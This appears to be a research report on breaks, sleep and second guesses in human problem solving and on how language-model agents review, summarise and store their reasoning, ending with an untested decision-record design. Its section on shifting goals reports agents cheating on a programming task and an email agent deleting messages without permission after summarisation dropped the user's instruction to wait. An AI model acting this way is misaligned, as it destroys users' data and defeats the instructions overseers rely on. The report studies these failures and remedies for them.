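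*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that breaks help. The average effect over 117 studies was 0.29 standard deviations, according to the review *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*. An effect of that size would put the average person who took a break ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. Breaks helped most on divergent thinking tasks, in which people try to produce many ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. They also helped more when people had worked longer on the problem beforehand.

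A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. For word puzzles that depend on a sudden insight, an easy task helped more than rest. This is hard to explain if a break helps only by relieving tiredness, since rest should then have worked at least as well.

Setting a problem aside, known as incubation, may help because the mind keeps working on it unconsciously, or because people forget the wrong idea that was blocking them. According to the 2014 review *Creativity*, the known influences on incubation don't settle which explanation is right, because relaxation, forgetting and a change of mental approach could all produce a benefit without unconscious work.

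Some newer evidence supports the view that setting a problem aside helps people forget the wrong idea. In 2017, Lu and colleagues reported that people were more creative when they alternated between two tasks, apparently because switching kept them from fixating on one approach. FORRT's online record of replications lists a successful replication from 2025 on its page *"Switching On" creativity*. Alternating leaves little time for unconscious work between attempts, so reduced fixation is the simpler explanation.

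The evidence that daydreaming helps is weaker. In 2012, Baird and colleagues found that people thought of more original uses for objects after an easy task that let their minds wander. Murray, Liang and colleagues found no such benefit in two studies with 443 participants, reported in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* In the first study, though, people knew about the creative task but hadn't tried it before the break, so they had no failed approach to forget. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) also found no effect on divergent thinking, although breaks helped in other ways. McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan did find a link in a writing task, reported in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (2025). The effect may depend on the task, or the link may reflect other ways in which people whose minds wander more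 differ from those whose minds wander less.

### Sleep and unconscious thought

Sleep could help by giving people a break, by strengthening their memory of the problem, or by reorganising what they know. In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave people a long series of number problems with a hidden shortcut. After eight hours, 59% of those who had slept found the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who had stayed awake. Each group had only 22 people, and later studies have disagreed about whether sleep produces insights.

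A newer study suggests that the stage of sleep matters. According to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News, 90 people in this preregistered experiment worked on a visual task with a hidden solution before and after a 20-minute nap. Insight was linked to N2 sleep, a somewhat deeper stage, but not to N1, the lightest. However, because researchers can't assign people to a stage of sleep, those who slept more deeply may have already been different, for example by being more relaxed about the task.

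A stronger claim is that people make better complex choices when they don't consciously think about them. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues described four imaginary cars to people, who then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. When each car had twelve features, the people who solved anagrams were more likely to choose the best car. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* cites a meta-analysis of 92 decision studies, which found that this kind of distraction improved decisions by an average of 0.22 standard deviations.

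That average is less convincing than it looks. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people, far more than in most of the earlier experiments, and found no advantage for distraction over deliberation. Their meta-analysis found that the positive results came mainly from small studies. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, and if researchers mostly publish the favourable ones, a meta-analysis can show a benefit that doesn't exist. Someone choosing a car therefore has little reason to expect that spending the evening on anagrams will lead to a better choice than thinking it over.

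### Changed exam answers

In a 2005 study, Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller examined the eraser marks on 1,561 multiple-choice exams. About 51% of changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another, a net gain of about 26 correct answers per hundred changes. Students are still often told to stick with their first answer. Kruger and colleagues argued that this advice survives because people regret changing a right answer more than keeping a wrong one, and so remember the harmful changes better.

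The exam results don't necessarily contradict the guessing experiments, in which second answers were worse. Vul and Pashler made everyone give a different answer to every question, while the students changed only the answers they had come to doubt. A student who had misread a question, or was reminded of something by a later one, had a good reason to change. The exam results support acting on a specific doubt, but don't suggest that students would gain by revising every answer.

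### When a language model checks its own work

A model that reviews its answers can correct mistakes but also spoil answers that were right. Suppose that it initially gets a proportion $a$ of answers right, and that its review corrects a proportion $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a proportion $b$ of the right ones. Review improves its score only if

$$(1-a)f > ab.$$

The better a model's first answers are, the more reliable a review has to be to improve them, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points and loses 3, ending at 69%. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, ending at 88.5%.

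Early language models often failed to improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. Review raised its score when the researchers used the correct answers to stop it from revising anything it had already got right, though this isn't practical when the answers are unknown. The model could sometimes fix a mistake but couldn't reliably tell where its mistakes were.

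Those models are now several generations old. Reasoning models learn through trial and error to check their work before they answer, so some of the reviewing now happens before the first answer. To improve that answer, a separate review has to find errors that those checks missed.

The text in a model's context also affects which errors it finds. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same errors either in a model's own earlier output or in a message from the user. The 14 models tested were much worse at correcting an error when it appeared to be their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could correct the errors but often didn't. Tsui planted these errors, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder for it to spot because they come from something it doesn't know.

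The result is a reason to have a model review its work in a fresh context, where the answer looks like somebody else's. This is similar to waiting until a person has forgotten how she reached her first estimate, but it requires no delay. However, a fresh reviewer can miss good reasons for the first attempt that the answer doesn't mention. For example, it might "correct" an odd line of code that was added to avoid a known fault.

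Outside feedback is useful because, unlike rereading, it brings in new information. A program's tests can reveal an error that the model would never have noticed on its own. Pan and colleagues used such feedback when they kept only the game instructions that improved play. If the test is reliable, the agent can detect a bad revision and go back to the earlier version.

Without such a test, a model might make better use of the same computation by solving the problem again from the beginning. For example, it could make three independent attempts at a yes-or-no question and give the most common answer.

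| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 35% |

Voting among a model's answers helps on questions where the model is right more often than not, and hurts on the others. It has no effect if the model gives the same answer every time. Huang and colleagues compared voting with mutual criticism in GPT-3.5, using nine responses per problem for each method. Copies of the model that criticised each other's answers reached 83% accuracy, while a simple vote among independent responses reached 88%. Researchers who claim that review improves a model's answers therefore need to compare it with a vote that uses as much computation, as well as with a single attempt.

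Voting can remove a model's random mistakes but not its consistent ones, and averaging one person's guesses has the same limit. A different model may help with the consistent mistakes, as a second person did in the casino data, if it doesn't share them. Two models trained on much the same text could easily share them.

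## How artificial agents store and resume their reasoning

A language model can return to its earlier work only if something has stored that work. Foster points out that the model alone is stateless, meaning it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. The software around the model gives an agent continuity by feeding earlier text back into each new prompt. A person who returns to an unfinished decision the next day has forgotten some of their earlier thinking, but an agent that starts a new session has only what the previous session stored.

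A language-model agent's nearest equivalent to a program's saved state is its full transcript. The transcript can outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of a long programming or research task produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold. Models also tend to perform worse as the context gets longer, which is called context rot. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software therefore starts condensing the transcript well before the window is full.

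### Keeping the transcript or summarising it

The simplest method is to add every action and result to the context and send all of it to the model at each step. This can work very well until the context window is full. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, which filled 97.5% of its window, and it answered every test question correctly. With 8,000 facts, the prompt didn't fit in the window, so the model couldn't answer.

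Most agent software now summarises and continues, a method called compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version:

1. The software detects that the remaining space has fallen below a threshold.
2. It asks the model for a summary of the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, current state and likely next steps.
3. It clears the context and puts back the summary, along with a short stretch of the most recent interaction.
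4. The agent carries on, and the next summary replaces this one.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, compared these methods on AppWorld, which has 168 test tasks in simulated apps, and on 95 office tasks from OfficeBench. They used small context windows so that the agent had to condense its history during a task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in all three of its attempts. (The source check in the last row is a remedy for errors in summaries, described below.)

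| Method | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Most recent steps only | 45.2 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Summary | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Summary with source check | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Summarising was much better than dropping old steps, but in three of the four columns it was worse than keeping everything. It also didn't always save computation. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna took 18.6 steps per task with summaries and 12.1 with the full transcript, so summarising used 16% more tokens overall.

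Summaries did less damage in the much longer tasks that Salle and colleagues tested, which included reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software summarised every 160,000 tokens or every 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the paper task at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The researchers suggest that summaries do less harm in such tasks because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its files, which stay on disk. They used only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each.

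The timing of a summary matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which software that summarised at fixed intervals did so in the middle of a line of reasoning. The summary left out four facts that the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess.

### Reasoning in chunks

A model can also run out of room while thinking about a single question. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small model to reason in chunks with a method called Delethink:

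1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The software deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000.
3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software repeats the deletion.

Five rounds allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, so it learns to write down what it will need before the software deletes the rest. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, this model did better than one trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with nothing deleted. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off.

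Splitting reasoning into chunks reduces computation because a standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its context. Reasoning for 96,000 tokens in one pass takes about $96{,}000^2/2$, or 4.6 billion, comparisons. Using 23 chunks of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.74 billion, even though the model processes the carried-over text twice. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that chunking would cut training time at about this length from 27 months to 7 on one H100 processor. Below about 32,000 tokens, chunking can be slower because the repeated processing outweighs the saving.

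The method suits problems whose important intermediate results fit in the carried-over text. Two larger models not trained in the method did about as well with it as without it on 7-by-7 crosswords, but did worse with it on 14-by-14 crosswords, probably because they lost words they had already found.

### Notes and task lists

An agent can also keep notes in files and read them later. Anthropic describes an early system for long programming jobs in which one agent turned the request into a task list, and another built one feature at a time and left material for the next session. According to AI Engineer (2026), that material included a feature list, a progress file, a history of code changes, a start-up script, and a flag for each feature recording whether it passed its tests. A new session could rerun those tests instead of trusting the flags. Anthropic's later system had separate agents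 for planning, building and evaluating, and InfoQ (2026) reports that each run took five to fifteen rounds and lasted up to four hours. These are engineers' accounts, not controlled experiments, so they don't show how much the notes contributed.

Zahn and Chana ran a controlled comparison of two ways to store 2,000 facts. After Claude condensed the facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length, it could answer only 40% of questions about them, and for the rest it replied that it didn't have the information. When the software instead stored each fact as a separate record with its source and looked it up by an exact key, Claude answered every question. But each fact concerned a particular drug and target, which made a natural key. An agent's reason for rejecting a plan three days ago is harder to label so that the agent will know to look for it in a later session.

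Salle and colleagues saved the complete transcript to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. Agents did no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Consolidating context into weights

Sleep-time compute produces text for a later prompt. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, instead had a model store recent context in its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In their study, from May 2026, some layers of the model keep a matrix $S$ of "fast weights", which changes as the model reads but never grows. A simple update rule is

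$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $k_t$ is a label for the new information, $v_t$ is its content, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to write the new item. The model then works as follows:

1. It reads until its context window is full.
2. It stops taking input and makes $N$ passes over the window, updating the fast weights each time.
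3. The software clears the window but keeps the fast weights.
4. When a question comes, the model answers in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning.

With one pass ($N = 1$), this is an existing type of model, which served as the baseline. In one test, the model read four rows of 24 zeros and ones, and later had to give the first digit each row would have after 32 rounds of a fixed updating rule. The baseline got about 10% of examples right, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to about 20% with two passes and over 30% with three or four. The amount to remember was the same each time, so the extra passes must have helped by doing some of the reasoning in advance.

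Lee and colleagues also adapted two existing language models and tested them on arithmetic word problems too long for their 2,000-token windows.

| Model and number of passes | Six-step problems, one pass | Six-step problems, extra passes | Eight-step problems, one pass | Eight-step problems, extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, four passes | 41.9% | 61.5% | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B, six passes | 74.2% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 38.8% |

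The models read the question before the rest of the problem, so they knew what to look for. They also couldn't reason in writing before answering, which leaves open whether a model that kept the text and reasoned when asked would do better. Training slows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. Fast weights have another drawback for an agent that has to revisit decisions, because nobody can read a matrix of them to find out why the agent reached a conclusion, or remove one false premise from the matrix.

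### Lost reasons and invented ones

A summary may keep a conclusion but lose the reasoning behind it. Salle and colleagues tested the effect of this loss by deleting the model's written reasoning before it summarised. GPT-5.4's score on the paper task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. Some models evidently do better when the reasoning is kept, while others can work from the actions and results alone.

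Summaries can also add information that the original record doesn't contain. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed AppWorld runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the task's earlier outputs, and three contradicted an output. For example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". In the summary, the request became a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line.

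Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary. Each new summary still contained about four, so the model was mostly producing new ones rather than copying old ones. An error can also spread through its effects, even if later summaries omit it. *RECAP* (2026) notes that one summary may influence many later actions and summaries, which makes it hard to work out during training which summary was at fault.

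Min and Chen's remedy is the source check in the earlier table. After each summary, a fast decision model called Jev estimates whether each entry contains information from the task's outputs or the previous summary, and the software deletes entries that probably don't. This improved reliability in all four settings and added less than $0.002 to the cost of each task. When the summarising model did the checking itself, reliability was lower than with no check in three of the four settings.

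Entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time, and those without one 90.6%, so the source check does not establish whether an entry is true. The check probably helps by removing invented instructions, since most of the deleted entries were pending tasks or requests. The previous summary counts as a source, so an error that passes the check once can serve as its own source in later checks. The check also deletes some useful entries. In one task it removed a note about who should receive a message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

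### Assumptions that outlive their reasons

Stored conclusions can go out of date, just as answers prepared in idle time can. Most of these tests measure what a summary loses, so there is less evidence about what happens when the outside world changes between sessions.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the company's software clear the context and start afresh. Anthropic later ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, and it gives the resets as an example of how an assumption can go out of date as models improve. The engineers could question the resets because they knew why they had added them, but someone who inherited the code without that explanation would have had to keep or remove them without knowing what they were for.

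### Goals that shift

Repeated summarising can change what an agent is trying to do. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual requirements, such as using only European servers, into an 88-turn conversation about a project. On average, 91% of the requirements survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. At the first round's rate, about 75% would have survived three rounds, so the first result underestimated the later losses. The model carried on confidently and broke the requirements it had lost.

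Salle and colleagues found a similar decline in the program-building task, whose instructions contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.9, although the summarising prompt called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The omissions don't explain why agents cheated in this experiment, because the cheating began before the first summary.

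In 44 real programming sessions, summaries of the conversation lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from its files, but the other two may exist only in the conversation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how summarising its context affects an agent's behaviour. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before summarising. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In one of these, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary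 had lost the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

One remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a list, which the software adds to every summary. Across three kinds of long conversation, this preserved 90–95% of instructions, compared with 1–12% for summaries alone. On test questions with two possible answers, the proportion of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Preserving an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, however. When the user restated the instruction in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

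### A decision record

The following design is original to this report, and nobody has tested it. A decision record stores a conclusion with the information needed to judge later whether to rely on it. It has six fields: the conclusion, marked as settled or provisional; its grounds, each with a source; its assumptions; the effort spent so far; the deadline; and the triggers for reopening it. A later session can use the grounds, assumptions and effort to apply Ferrero's conditions for relying on an earlier decision.

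The software keeps the user's instructions word for word in a separate list, as Wang and colleagues do, and the agent can't rewrite that list when it summarises. The software also tracks the deadline and any trigger it can detect, so the agent doesn't have to remember them.

When the agent returns to a decision, it reads the record and follows these steps:

1. If a trigger has occurred or an assumption has failed, reopen the decision. Mark the conclusion provisional and identify which grounds the change affects.
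2. If the conclusion is settled, act on it.
3. If it is provisional, estimate the value of computation for the next piece of thinking. If it is not positive, or the deadline leaves no time, act on the provisional conclusion.
4. If more thinking is worthwhile, defer it when useful news is coming or another decision needs the time more, provided there will still be time to finish. Write the time to resume in the record. Otherwise, think further now, update the record and return to step 1.

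### Choosing a courier on Tuesday

The agent in the earlier example had four decisions due on Tuesday. It spent two hours on each one on Monday and then needed half an hour to pick each one up again. If writing a record takes five minutes and cuts that half hour to ten minutes, each decision gets three and three-quarter hours of deliberation instead of three and a half.

Suppose one decision is which courier a shop should use for its 10,000 parcels next year. On Monday evening, the record reads as follows.

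| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Provisional: use courier A |
| Grounds | A charges $6 for a light parcel and $15 for a heavy one; B charges $7 and $10 (Monday's written quotes) |
| Assumptions | One parcel in ten is heavy (last year's sales records); neither contract adds surcharges (not checked) |
| Effort spent | Two hours of a planned four, on prices and reliability |
| Deadline | Tuesday, 5 p.m. |
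| Reopen if | More than one parcel in six will be heavy, or either courier changes its prices |

If a share $x$ of the parcels is heavy, A charges an average of $6 + 9x$ dollars per parcel and B charges $7 + 3x$. When one parcel in ten is heavy, A is cheaper, at $6.90 against $7.30. The two charge the same when one in six is heavy, and the first trigger is based on that share. The agent deferred the rest of the work on Monday because the other three decisions needed the time more.

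On Tuesday morning no trigger has occurred, and the conclusion is provisional. Reading A's contract would take 90 minutes, and the agent values an hour spent on its other decisions at $100. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the contract includes a surcharge of $1 per parcel. If it does, switching to B would save 60 cents per parcel, or $6,000 in total. The expected gain from reading is therefore $1,200, compared with $150 worth of time, so the agent reads the contract. It finds no surcharge and marks the conclusion settled, but the shop's owner can't sign until four.

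At two o'clock, the owner mentions that the shop will start selling cast-iron pans, which will raise the share of heavy parcels to one in four. That sets off the trigger, and the agent reopens the decision. The price quotes still hold, so it only has to redo the sum. B is now cheaper, at $7.75 against $8.25. But nobody has read B's contract. With the same one-in-five chance of a $1 surcharge, checking it has an expected gain of $1,000, so the agent spends another 90 minutes reading it. It finds nothing wrong and recommends B before four.

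### Where the procedure could fail

The result depends on rough guesses. If the agent had put the chance of a surcharge in A's contract at 2%, the expected gain would have been $120, and it would have skipped reading the contract. The value of $100 an hour is also a guess. Reading B's contract takes 90 minutes from the other three decisions, and if those are badly behind by then, an hour may be worth far more.

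A record can also preserve a mistake and make it look well founded. Suppose last year's sales records were wrong and one parcel in five was already heavy. B would have been $2,000 a year cheaper all along, but the record would give a source for the wrong figure and no trigger would occur. The agent could reduce this risk by checking any assumption close to the point where the decision would change, such as the recorded figure of one in ten, which is fairly close to the threshold of one in six.

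Triggers cover only events the agent anticipated on Monday. A strike by A's drivers would not set one off, so the agent also needs occasional checks, spaced by the checking-interval rule. For a contract that someone signs once, the most useful check is just before signing.

The agent may also misuse the record by marking a conclusion settled too early, or by reading an instruction and ignoring it, as the email agent sometimes did. Software can block the contract from being sent while a trigger is outstanding, but it can't check whether the agent wrote down its real reasons. Writing and reading records can also take longer than deciding again, for example if the records take fifteen minutes and the decision deserves only ten.
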